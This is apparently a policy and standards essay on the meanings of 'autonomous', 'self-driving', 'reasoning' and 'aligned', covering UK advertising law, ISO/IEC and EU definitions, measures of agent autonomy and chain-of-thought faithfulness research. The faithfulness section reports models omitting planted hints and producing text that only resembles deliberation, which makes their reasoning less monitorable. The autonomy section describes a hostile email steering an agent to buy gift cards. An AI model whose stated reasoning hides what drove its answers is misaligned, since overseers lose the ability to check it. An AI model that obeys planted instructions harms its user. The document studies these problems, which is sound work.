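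*New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists eight restricted terms, along with their grammatical variations: "automated", "autonomous", "automated driving", "autonomous driving", "self-driving", "driverless", "drive itself" and "drive autonomously". "Automated" and "autonomous" are restricted only as descriptions of the whole vehicle, so a company may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking" if it doesn't suggest that the car drives itself.

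The British list overlaps with SAE's, but the two treat the same words quite differently.

| Expression | SAE J3016, 2021 edition | British advertising from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicle | Rejected | Authorised vehicles only |
| Automated vehicle | Rejected | Authorised vehicles only |
| Self-driving | Rejected | Authorised vehicles only |
| Driverless | Not on the list of deprecated terms | Authorised vehicles only |
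| Unmanned, robotic | Rejected | Not on the list |
| Autopilot | Not on the list of deprecated terms | Not on the list, but a business may not use it to confuse drivers |

An engineer who follows SAE would not call any car "self-driving", even a fully capable one, but a British advertiser may do so once the government has authorised the car. Parliament put "automated vehicles" in the title of the Act and used "autonomously" in its text. It seems to have objected only to using such words for cars that need a driver.

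Because no list can anticipate every brand name, section 79 creates a broader offence. A business may not promote a product in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. This could cover "Autopilot", depending on the rest of the advertisement. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", the name that California accepted, appears to carry more legal risk because it contains a listed term, even with "(Supervised)" added.

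Parliament also dealt with the problem that nobody can conclusively test a car's SAE level. Under section 79, a court must assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot drive itself safely and legally. A manufacturer therefore can't defend an advertisement by arguing that its car is more capable than the government thinks, or that engineers designed it for Level 4. It must get the car authorised before using the word, whatever it intended the car to do.

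A conviction can bring an unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or both. Managers can be personally liable if they consented to the offence or caused it by neglect. Misleading claims may also breach general consumer law, which lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

The restrictions are also limited to businesses that promote or supply products, so a newspaper can still write about "driverless cars" and an engineer can still use "autonomous" in a paper. A business has a defence if nobody could reasonably have taken the word to refer to automation. The UK government's consultation form, *Automated vehicles*, gave the example of "self-drive van hire", which customers understand to mean that they will drive the van. The rules have not yet started, so it is unknown whether they reduce confusion. A survey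 of drivers before and after January 2027 could help to show whether they do.

### What the standard achieved without the law

SAE could not force engineers to use its vocabulary, but they had a practical reason to adopt it, because people who design a car together need to agree on who is supposed to be watching the road. Government departments and journalists also found SAE's levels of driving automation useful. They didn't have the engineers' reason to give up "autonomous" or "self-driving", though, and many used those words alongside the levels.

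Advertisers had a reason to resist. In California, the only thing known to have made Tesla act was a case that threatened its licences, which the DMV decided more than seven years after the campaigners' letter. The penalty came from the DMV, but SAE's standard also contributed, because the judge reportedly used its levels to explain what the cars could not do and why the name "Autopilot" was misleading.

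For AI, this favours defining words over rejecting them. To act against a misleading claim that a model is "autonomous", a regulator would need to state what the model still relies on a person to do, and an official list that merely deprecated the word would not help with that. California's approach doesn't depend on a list, so it could also cover claims about "reasoning" or "aligned" models, but the regulator would have to show that the claim was false or misleading.

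Britain's approach would be harder to copy. Its protected terms depend on a decision the government has to make anyway, which is whether to let a vehicle drive itself on public roads. A law that reserved "aligned" for authorised models would need a public body to authorise them, and that body would have to decide what the models should be aligned with and what evidence was enough. Until somebody can answer those questions, a legislature could forbid companies to advertise models as "aligned", but it could not say which models qualified for the term.

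## "Autonomous": conflicting definitions and measurable parts

"Aligned" has little official wording for a committee to build on, but standards bodies and legislators have defined autonomy for AI systems, robots, tractors and drones, and their definitions conflict. Kugele and colleagues point out that without a shared notion of autonomy, researchers struggle to compare work from different fields.

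A buyer or regulator could consult any of five official texts on the meaning of "autonomous". ISO/IEC 22989 covers AI in general, and ISO 8373 (ISO, 2021) covers robots. The EU's AI Act uses "autonomy" to define an AI system, and the European Commission explains how it reads the word in *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The EU's Machinery Regulation defines "autonomous mobile machinery", such as a driverless tractor. BSI Flex 1903, a vocabulary from the British standards body (BSI, 2024), defines autonomy for drones and other new aircraft.

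| Text | Written for | What autonomy means |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI systems | The system can modify its "intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight |
| ISO 8373 | Robots | The robot can perform intended tasks, "based on current state and sensing", without human intervention |
| EU AI Act | AI systems | The system has "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the degree can vary |
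| EU Machinery Regulation | Mobile machinery | The machine has a mode that ensures all essential safety functions in its working area "without permanent interaction of an operator" |
| BSI Flex 1903 | New kinds of aircraft | A scale that describes the level of human oversight and control |

The definitions disagree most about goals. In ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system can change its own purpose. The other four texts define autonomy only by how far a system can do a given job without human help. According to *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others that explicitly treat the goal as fixed. For example, an expert forum at the German academy acatech called a system autonomous only if it could achieve a predetermined goal independently.

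Specialists can misread the definition of autonomy in ISO/IEC 22989. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) cites it as an example of defining autonomy by the absence of human oversight. But under that definition, a system that cannot change its goal is not autonomous, even if nobody oversees it.

### Why ISO/IEC call an agent "automated"

ISO/IEC 22989 distinguishes automated, autonomous and heteronomous systems. An automated system functions without human intervention under specified conditions. An autonomous system can change its goal or domain of use without outside control. A heteronomous system is constrained by outside intervention, control or oversight. "Heteronomous" comes from the Greek for "under another's law", and philosophers since Kant have contrasted it with "autonomous", or "under one's own law".

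A dishwasher is automated because nobody has to turn the spray arms. It is also heteronomous, because a person picks the programme and can stop the machine by opening the door. It would be autonomous in ISO/IEC's sense only if it could change its own task from washing dishes to something else.

ISO/IEC define an AI agent as an "automated" entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. An agent can choose every step towards a goal without being able to change the goal, so the definition doesn't need the word "autonomous". The ISO/IEC entry for "AI system" likewise has a note about "varying levels of automation", where the AI Act has "varying levels of autonomy".

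ISO's robot committee, however, calls a machine autonomous if it does its assigned job alone, which is nearly what SC 42 calls automation. A draft revision from December 2025 keeps the robot committee's definition (ISO, 2025). The draft also defines an "autonomous mode" and gives the example of a service robot waiting for a command.

SC 42's three words also leave a gap. A space probe that has lost radio contact and continues its survey doesn't fit the definition of "heteronomous", because nobody can intervene, or of "autonomous", because it can't change its goal. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) seems to close the gap by describing heteronomous systems as a spectrum from direct control to no external control. That makes the probe heteronomous, but few people outside the committee would understand the word that way.

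The entry for autonomy also has a drafting fault. It gives "autonomy" and "autonomous" the same definition, which begins "characteristic of a system". ISO's rules require that a definition can replace its term in a sentence, but this one can't replace the adjective, because "an autonomous agent" would become "a characteristic of a system agent". BSI avoids this by defining the noun and the adjective separately. Under BSI's definitions, any aircraft system has a level of autonomy, but an "autonomous operation" is one in which the human is out of the loop.

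### One personal agent under five definitions

Suppose a user connects a personal agent, like those sold in 2026, to an email account and a bank card. The agent answers routine messages and buys household goods. It can spend up to £50 on an order without asking, but needs the user's approval for more expensive orders. The user can pause it at any time, and only the user can raise the limit.

| Definition | Is the agent autonomous? |
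|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | No. It is automated, and the user keeps control of its goal and limits |
| ISO 8373, borrowed from robots | Yes for a £20 order, no for a £200 order |
| EU AI Act | Yes, to some degree |
| EU Machinery Regulation, borrowed from machines | Yes, if safeguards such as the spending limit work without constant supervision |
| BSI Flex 1903, borrowed from aircraft | It has some level of autonomy, and the £20 order is an autonomous operation |

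The AI Act's test is the easiest to pass. The European Commission excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it generates an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly. A spam filter would pass as easily as the personal agent. The Commission describes the two ends of the range, fully manual and fully autonomous, but no steps between them. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted. When the Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that they would not help the people who had to interpret the Act.

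The Machinery Regulation ties autonomy to safety, so if a fault disabled the agent's spending limit, the agent would stop counting as autonomous just when it could do the most damage. bidt makes the same objection about machines and thinks it would be more natural to say that the machine was no longer safe.

Under the regulation, a machine can be autonomous and still have a supervisor. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery industry, describes a supervisor who receives alerts and can stop the machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position. These rules apply from 20 January 2027. Under a British legal schedule, *Advanced robotics*, a robot can likewise have "the characteristic of autonomy" even if manual control complements its independent actions.

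The choice of definition could decide a dispute over a purchase. If a contract promised an "autonomous agent" and cited the robot definition, the seller could argue that an agent that buys printer ink by itself fulfils the contract. If the contract cited ISO/IEC 22989, the seller would have promised an agent that can change its own purpose, which few customers would want if it could also spend their money.

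Conflicting definitions could cause a regulator worse trouble if a rule required every autonomous agent to have a stop button. Under the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, the rule would not cover the personal agent. Any agent it did cover might stop counting as autonomous once the button was fitted, because the button would give a person the outside control that the definition excludes. Under the AI Act's definition, the same rule would require a stop button on a spam filter.

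### Approval, permissions and control

A standard could avoid these disputes by addressing the specific things that make people call an agent autonomous, such as which actions need a person's approval. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) defines autonomy for one task at a time. An agent is autonomous with respect to a task if it can turn a request for that task into a sequence of actions that fulfils the request without the user's intervention. The personal agent can then be autonomous for ink but not for flights, so the product doesn't need a single label.

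To check this, a tester could make 500 requests and count how many actions the agent took without waiting for approval. The count would measure how the agent behaves but not how carefully people supervise it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed, so a standard that counted only approvals would have missed much of their supervision.

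Permissions are easier to check, because the settings show which accounts the agent can open, how much it can spend and whether it can delete anything. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes inspecting the code that runs an agent and scoring it for the agent's possible impact and for human oversight. An inspector doesn't have to run the agent, which saves money and avoids accidents. But the code shows only what an agent can do, and an agent with permission to email every contact may never do it.

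It also matters whether a person can take over. An ISO/IEC specification sets two conditions for control over an AI system: the system must show its state to a controller and carry out the controller's instructions. A tester could press "pause" while the agent was working through ten orders and count how many still went out. The specification also covers what it takes to hand over control, including time, and warns that some side effects are irreversible. For example, pausing an agent won't recall an email it has already sent.

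In ISO/IEC's wording, the controller can be a human or "another external agent", so a second program that watches the first would count as control. The AI Act's wording is about independence from humans, and a law would need to address this difference.

### How long agents work unaided

Researchers use time to measure autonomy in two ways that are easy to confuse. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic has measured how long its agent keeps working before it stops. These measures can differ widely because an agent might finish in ten minutes a job that would take a person all day.

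In its 2025 study, METR timed people with the relevant skills on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and fitted a curve to each agent's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, it was a little under an hour. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

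By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do most of the tasks in the set, and METR had few long ones. Companies have since released stronger models, so this figure understates what current agents can do.

A 50% chance of success may be acceptable for a programming task if somebody checks the result, but not for an agent making purchases with a bank card. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to b = 1. If the same curve held for a model with a 14.5-hour horizon, it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes or less. This is a rough extrapolation from software tasks, which may be a poor guide to shopping. Still, a standard that uses a time horizon needs to state the success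 rate and the kind of task.

Anthropic reports much shorter working times. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Among the longest 0.1% of turns, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. These times depend on what users ask for as well as what the agent can do. Regulators would want this measure if they worry about unsupervised activity, and METR's if they worry about what an agent could achieve.

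### Whether an agent can change its goal

Changing goals is central to ISO/IEC's definition and is the hardest part to test, because agents routinely set themselves smaller goals. If a user asks for cheaper printing and the agent buys a new printer instead of ink, one observer may see a changed goal and another a sensible way of reaching the original one. The European Commission distinguishes a system's internal objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends. An inspector can read the stated purpose and compare it with what the agent did, but can't read the objectives as directly.

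A hostile message makes the definition even harder to apply. Suppose an email contains hidden instructions to buy gift cards for a stranger, and the agent follows them. The user has lost control of the agent and its goal has changed, but the change came from outside intervention, so it doesn't make the agent autonomous in ISO/IEC's sense.

A standard could instead use a narrower criterion, such as whether the agent can edit its standing instructions, its spending limit or its list of permissions. An inspector can check whether it has access to those settings, and a tester can send it hostile emails. Passing would not prove that the agent always pursues what the user wants. ISO/IEC acknowledge that nobody can determine all of a deep learning model's possible outputs in advance, so a system may have states that its designers never identified.

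### Levels of agent autonomy

Several proposals combine some of these parts into a scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. This seems right, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a simple script run unsupervised for years. The paper also suggests certificates stating an agent's level.

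*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several other scales, which start from different ideas. One, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, adapts SAE's driving levels. At Level 4, an agent can perform all tasks by itself in certain circumstances, and at Level 5 it needs no oversight. Another, by Morris and colleagues, links higher autonomy to progress towards general AI, which ties autonomy back to capability. The policy group interface proposes five levels for legal purposes, with responsibility moving from users to developers as users lose control. A developer would then have a reason to claim a low level, as car makers do under SAE's scale.

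*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) gives each level a verifiable criterion. At Level 2, a company's system recommends actions from a fixed catalogue, logs every recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. At Level 3, it carries out actions of low or moderate importance and hands off anything outside its domain. At Level 4, it may also carry out highly important actions within a bounded domain, subject to rules that include reversibility.

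The personal agent would probably be at Level 3 on this scale, because it buys cheap goods by itself and refers expensive ones to the user. On the scale adapted from driving, it looks more like Level 4, because it works alone in certain circumstances. On the scale of user roles, the user is an approver (the fourth of five roles) for a £200 order and an observer (the fifth) for a £20 order. "A Level 4 agent" is therefore no clearer than "an autonomous agent" unless the writer names the scale.

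A scale can also have gaps. The six levels in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* run from a deterministic system to one that can modify or copy itself. Systems at the second level are deterministic but not transparent, and those at the third are transparent but not deterministic. An agent built on a language model is often neither, and if it also can't adapt, it fits no level exactly. Measuring each property separately would avoid this problem.

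Some buyers will not have access to an agent's code or settings. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) proposes judging a system's level of autonomy from its observable behavior. This would help buyers check a seller's claims, although an observer can miss an ability that the system did not use during the observation.

### Could the parts replace the word?

In a requirement or a test report, measurements of these parts could replace the word "autonomous". The maker of the personal agent, for example, could publish something like the following (the figures are invented).

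| Part | Claim | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent asks before any order above £50 and before writing to a new contact | Make 500 requests and count the actions that skipped approval |
| Permissions | It can read and send email and spend £200 a month, but cannot delete email | Inspect the account settings |
| Unaided work | It completed 480 of 500 test orders without help | Repeat the test |
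| Control | It starts no new action more than five seconds after the user presses "pause" | Press "pause" at random moments |
| Goal | It cannot edit its instructions or limits | Inspect its access, then try to change them through hostile emails |

A buyer can compare two agents line by line, and a regulator can make a rule about one line without settling what autonomy is. The rule about stop buttons could apply to any agent that spends money without approval, which would cover the personal agent but not the spam filter. The EU's Machinery Regulation already treats one part separately. According to a European Parliament summary, it requires an outside body to assess certain safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". This duty applies whether or not the machine is autonomous.

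The single word still draws attention to combinations better than separate measures do. An agent that works for ten hours with no permissions can do little harm, and so can one with wide permissions that asks before every step. An agent that has wide permissions, never asks and works all night can do much more, and a reader who checks five lines one at a time may not notice. Seeing "autonomous" at the top of the page would at least prompt the reader to consider the combination. The word is also short enough for a title or a search, and ISO (2025) used "autonomy" in this way when it published ISO 7334, a set of levels for earth-moving machinery.

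If SC 42 keeps the word for these purposes, BSI's definition would work better than its own, because most of the other texts also mean something close to a scale of human oversight and control. SC 42 could then give the ability to change goals a plainer name, such as "goal modification". It would have to update the standards that rely on ISO/IEC 22989 at the same time, or its standards would use "autonomous" in two different senses.

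A broad term also helps a law keep applying as technology changes. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, before companies sold personal agents that shop with a customer's bank card. The Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers those agents without an amendment, whereas a list of permissions written in 2024 might well have left out the use of a bank card.

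## "Reasoning": three meanings and the evidence for each

People who call an AI product a "reasoning model" may mean that it writes text before it answers, that it can solve problems requiring many steps of inference, or that its text shows how it reached the answer. A model can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, but a buyer who hears one claim may assume all three. Anyone who can see a model's whole output can check whether it writes before answering. Recent results in mathematics leave little doubt that models can solve problems requiring many steps, but it is much less certain that their text shows how they do it.

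### How developers train and run a reasoning model

A language model takes in some text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software adds that token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers turn such a model into a reasoning model with further training. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the process using R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

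1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions.
2. The model generates attempts at each problem. An attempt consists of intermediate tokens followed by a marked answer.
3. The program checks the answers.
4. The training software adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it becomes more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones.

The program usually checks only the answer. If an attempt contains a mistake but ends with the right answer, the training reinforces the mistake along with the rest of the attempt. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, produced intermediate tokens that mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek then retrained it on carefully chosen English examples. Kambhampati and colleagues report that this made its answers less accurate.

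*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user asking for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A model may first write that the longest side is 13 cm, then add the three sides to get 30 cm. Once "13" is in the text, it is part of the input for every later token, so the model doesn't have to work it out again.

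But *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the written text may be wrong and that the model may not use it in later computation. In the triangle problem, a model might write that the longest side is 16 cm, then add 13 instead and give the right perimeter without correcting the 16. Researchers have documented errors of this kind.

### Writing before answering

With an open-weight model such as R1, anyone can read and count the intermediate tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show customers the actual tokens, though they charge for them. A customer who opens the "reasoning" panel of a commercial chatbot may therefore be reading a summary that the company's software produced separately.

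The tokens need not be readable. Some researchers are training models to pass lists of numbers instead of words from one step to the next, and there is some evidence that this improves accuracy. A definition of "reasoning model" that required text would exclude such a model even if it solved harder problems than its predecessors.

### Solving problems that take many steps

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, questioned whether reasoning models could carry out long chains of steps. It tested the models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

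Critics blamed the tests for the models' failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that the same models did very well with 15 disks if they could write a short program that printed the moves. This was weaker evidence than it looked, since many textbooks contain such a program and the models may have remembered it. The Apple researchers had a good answer to the objection that the models had run out of space. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the models typically went wrong after about 40 moves.

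Later models have largely settled this dispute. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. The conjecture, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

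*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. Lean would have rejected the proof if a single step had failed. The day after Alpöge announced the proof, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it (quoted in Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

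Because Alpöge guided the work, the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. But an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem in May, and nobody could have copied either solution from a textbook. If "reasoning" means getting from premises to a conclusion through many steps, AI systems can now help do it at the highest level of mathematics.

The proof reveals much less about how Claude works. Lean verified that the theorem follows from the premises, which doesn't depend on how anyone found the argument. Alpöge released the code without a paper explaining it, and even a complete explanation of the mathematics wouldn't show what happened inside Claude when it produced the crucial suggestion.

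### Does the text show how the model reached its answer?

Researchers call a model's text "faithful" if it correctly describes what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues set four conditions. Each written step must affect the answer. The answer must depend on the written steps, not on an unmentioned factor. The text must disclose every critical cause, though not every calculation inside the model. The steps should also be logically sound, although Barez and colleagues concede that if a model reasons badly, an accurate account of its reasoning would be unsound.

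Many researchers seem to take faithfulness for granted. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned chains of thought in their abstracts, and had a language model classify excerpts from them. In 217 papers, a method or a safety claim relied on the chain of thought as an account of what the model had done. The proportion was higher in medical AI, at 14 of 35 papers. These counts are rough, but they suggest that specialists as well as the public can read too much into chains of thought. They don't show whether the word "reasoning" caused this. The problem may also grow, since Pachocki and colleagues expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as OpenAI's models improve (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

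A model's written steps seem to affect its answer more when the problem is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a small model had solved correctly, altered one written step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics and 40.9% of the time on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

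The alterations differed between those two sets of problems, so Jia and Mu also made a comparison using the same kind of alteration. Changing a number misled the model in 64.5% of cases on difficult arithmetic, about 16 times as often as on school mathematics. On easy problems the model mostly got the answer without relying on the altered step. But the experiment shows only whether the text influences the answer. A model could follow every written step and still be influenced by something it never mentioned. Jia and Mu tested only fairly small models, and one trained on R1's output was less likely to follow the false steps.

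Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models, R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They stopped each model at various points in its text and tried to predict its final answer in two ways. A small program made one prediction from the model's internal activity, and another language model made a second from only the text so far.

On general knowledge questions, the internal activity often revealed the answer long before the text did, so the model had in effect settled on an answer while still producing text that looked like deliberation. On graduate-level science questions, R1's internal activity and text became informative at nearly the same rate. The average gap between the two rates was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on the general knowledge questions. For GPT-OSS, the gap fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so its text still became informative more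 slowly than its internal activity on the harder questions.

Another common method is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, researchers check whether its text mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of such cases. But they argue that an account can leave something out and still be accurate about the rest. When one of the models produced 16 answers to each question, at least one answer mentioned the professor nearly 90% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata instead.

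This is a fair criticism of treating an unmentioned hint as proof that the whole text is false. But a mention in one of the 15 other answers doesn't help a doctor who reads only one. The larger models in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) also left out most hints. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%.

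Planted hints are artificial, and failures seem to be rarer on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% for one commercial model but was 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This test catches only contradictions, so a model could pass it and still omit the real cause of its answer.

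### The case against calling the text "reasoning"

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens make models more accurate, but object to the assumption that a person can read the tokens as the steps that led to the answer. R1's developers, for example, drew attention to an "aha moment" in its text. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but Kambhampati and colleagues think R1 has only added another token to its input.

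Their main evidence comes from mazes, because a program can check every step of a maze search, which is nearly impossible with pages of R1's English. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), the same group trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from the correct paths alone. Others also learned from a record of how a standard search program had found each path. A third set learned from correct paths that were each paired with the search record from a different maze.

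| Training examples | Correct paths in familiar mazes | Correct paths in unfamiliar, cave-like mazes | Valid search records among the correct answers, familiar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.1% | No record |
| Path and its own search record | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Path and another maze's search record | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |

Models trained on irrelevant records did slightly better in familiar mazes than models trained on correct ones. The records that the first group wrote before answering never described a valid search of the given maze, so nobody could have learned from them how the models solved the mazes. When the researchers mixed correct and irrelevant records in the training data, accuracy fell, and they suspect that a consistent pattern helps the model more than a meaningful one.

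Rewarding correct answers didn't make the records more reliable. In a second set of models, further training raised accuracy on familiar mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct answers with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Text length was also a poor guide to a maze's difficulty. One model sometimes wrote until it ran out of space even when the maze had no walls.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that intermediate tokens are additions to the prompt that the model has learned to make. If T is the task and A is the added text, the model learns to produce an A for which

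P(correct answer given T and A) > P(correct answer given T alone)

This condition doesn't require A to make sense to a person. The group worries that people will trust it anyway. In another of the group's studies, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one when they saw the tokens or a summary of them.

Other experiments suggest that the content of the text does matter, at least in larger models. Wang and Reid's *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared shorter and longer texts that the same model wrote for the same question, using the same plan. Among the 25 models tested, extra length by itself made little difference to most of the reasoning models. The longer texts that did help tended to contain checks on earlier work. In a separate experiment, irrelevant filler of the same length as a fuller explanation brought none of its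 benefit.

These findings are easier to reconcile with the maze results if we distinguish training from use. Valmeekam and colleagues showed what a model can learn to do when trained on irrelevant text. Jia and Mu altered the text written by models that had already learned from ordinary language, and on hard problems those models often followed the false step. So the maze results don't show that R1's text is irrelevant to its answers. However, Valmeekam's group reports broadly similar results after retraining a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text.

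The mathematics also limits how often a model can skip intermediate steps. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), no training method can compress a truly serial task, in which each step needs the result of the one before, into a few tokens. The "aha" example is weaker than it seems, too. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in answers where the model's internal prediction also changed sharply, although the two didn't consistently happen at the same moment.

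None of this refutes the narrower claim that people shouldn't treat the text as an explanation. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens are an important part of the process and can sometimes be read as logical steps, but are not a faithful explanation of the computation. This position seems the most defensible. It gives good reason to avoid calling the text "reasoning", but not to deny that the system which proved a theorem can reason.

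### "Inference", "knowledge" and their notes

ISO/IEC 22989 has no entry for "reasoning" among its terms related to AI, but it defines "inference" as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". A note allows raw data to be a premise. A program that takes the pixels of a photograph and outputs "cat" would therefore seem to make an inference, and so to reason, though vendors would not call it a reasoning model. Another note applies "inference" to both the process and its result, so the Riemann proof could count as an inference regardless of what happened inside Claude.

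If SC 42 deprecated "reasoning", it would have to rewrite this entry. It could instead keep the word and add a note, as it did with "knowledge". That note states only that the word does not imply understanding, so people who think models do understand, such as Cappelen and Dever, can accept it. But the committee has not always been this careful with its wording. A note under "task" states that actions can be "physical or cognitive" and lists computing predictions among its examples.

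The note under "ground truth" is a better example to follow. Engineers use that term for the labels in their data and could wrongly assume that a label matches the real world. The note warns that it may not. A note on "reasoning" could likewise warn that the word does not imply that intermediate tokens show how a model reached its answer. Kambhampati and Cappelen could both agree with that.

The standard's likely readers include specialists like those who wrote the 217 papers, so the note could reach some of the people who need it. But the "AutonoDrive" experiment suggested that a note may not be enough. A standard for medical AI should therefore also forbid companies to offer intermediate tokens as the only evidence of how a model reached a diagnosis.

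### Three draft entries

A committee could give each meaning its own entry and apply ISO's rules for definitions.

| Meaning | Draft term | Draft definition |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer | intermediate tokens | tokens, other than commands to outside tools, that a language model generates after its input and before its final answer |
| Many steps of inference | reasoning | series of inferences in which the conclusion of at least one is a premise of another |
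| Text that explains the answer | faithful trace | intermediate tokens that identify every important cause of a model's answer and correctly describe how those causes produced it |

The definition of "intermediate tokens" is acceptable because it can replace the term in a sentence, it isn't circular, and anyone with access to the output can apply it. It needs the exception for tools, since it would otherwise cover an agent's request to a search engine. Kambhampati and colleagues also treat such requests separately, because the requests must mean something to a system outside the model. Random words would also meet the definition, so the committee has the best grounds to deprecate "reasoning" when it refers to this concept.

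The definition of "reasoning" is circular because it relies on "inference", which ISO/IEC define as a kind of reasoning. The committee could fix this by redefining "inference" as the derivation of a conclusion from premises.

The repaired definition is still broad. A pocket calculator that adds 3 and 4, then adds 5 to the result, would qualify. The committee might accept this, because computer scientists have applied the term "automated reasoning" to simple programs for decades. "Reasoning" would also no longer imply that a system does it well, so a company that wanted to claim this would have to report which problems its model had solved. The committee would also need to decide whether a model reasons when it recites a memorised proof, since the model may not have derived any of the inferences in it.

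"Faithful trace" meets the formal rules but would be nearly useless in an inspection, because nobody can yet identify every important cause of a large model's answer. Each faithfulness experiment tests only part of the definition. Like the British definition of an autonomous weapon, the term might cover nothing that exists. A test report would be more useful, such as "In 400 questions where a planted hint changed the answer, the text mentioned the hint in 100" (the figures are invented). A hospital could compare two models this way without deciding whether either is faithful in general.

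The committee would still need an entry for "reasoning model", since companies sell products under that name. It could define the phrase as a language model trained to generate intermediate tokens before its final answer. It should add a note that the name does not imply that the answers are correct or that the intermediate tokens explain them.

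## "Aligned": with whom, on what, and shown how

An inspector can recognise a "reasoning model" by the tokens it generates before its answer. Nobody can recognise an aligned model by looking only at the model, because "aligned" describes a relation, much as "compatible" does. Someone who buys a compatible charger needs to know which phone it fits, and a garage that aligns a car's wheels measures their angles against the manufacturer's settings. A complete claim about an AI model would have the form

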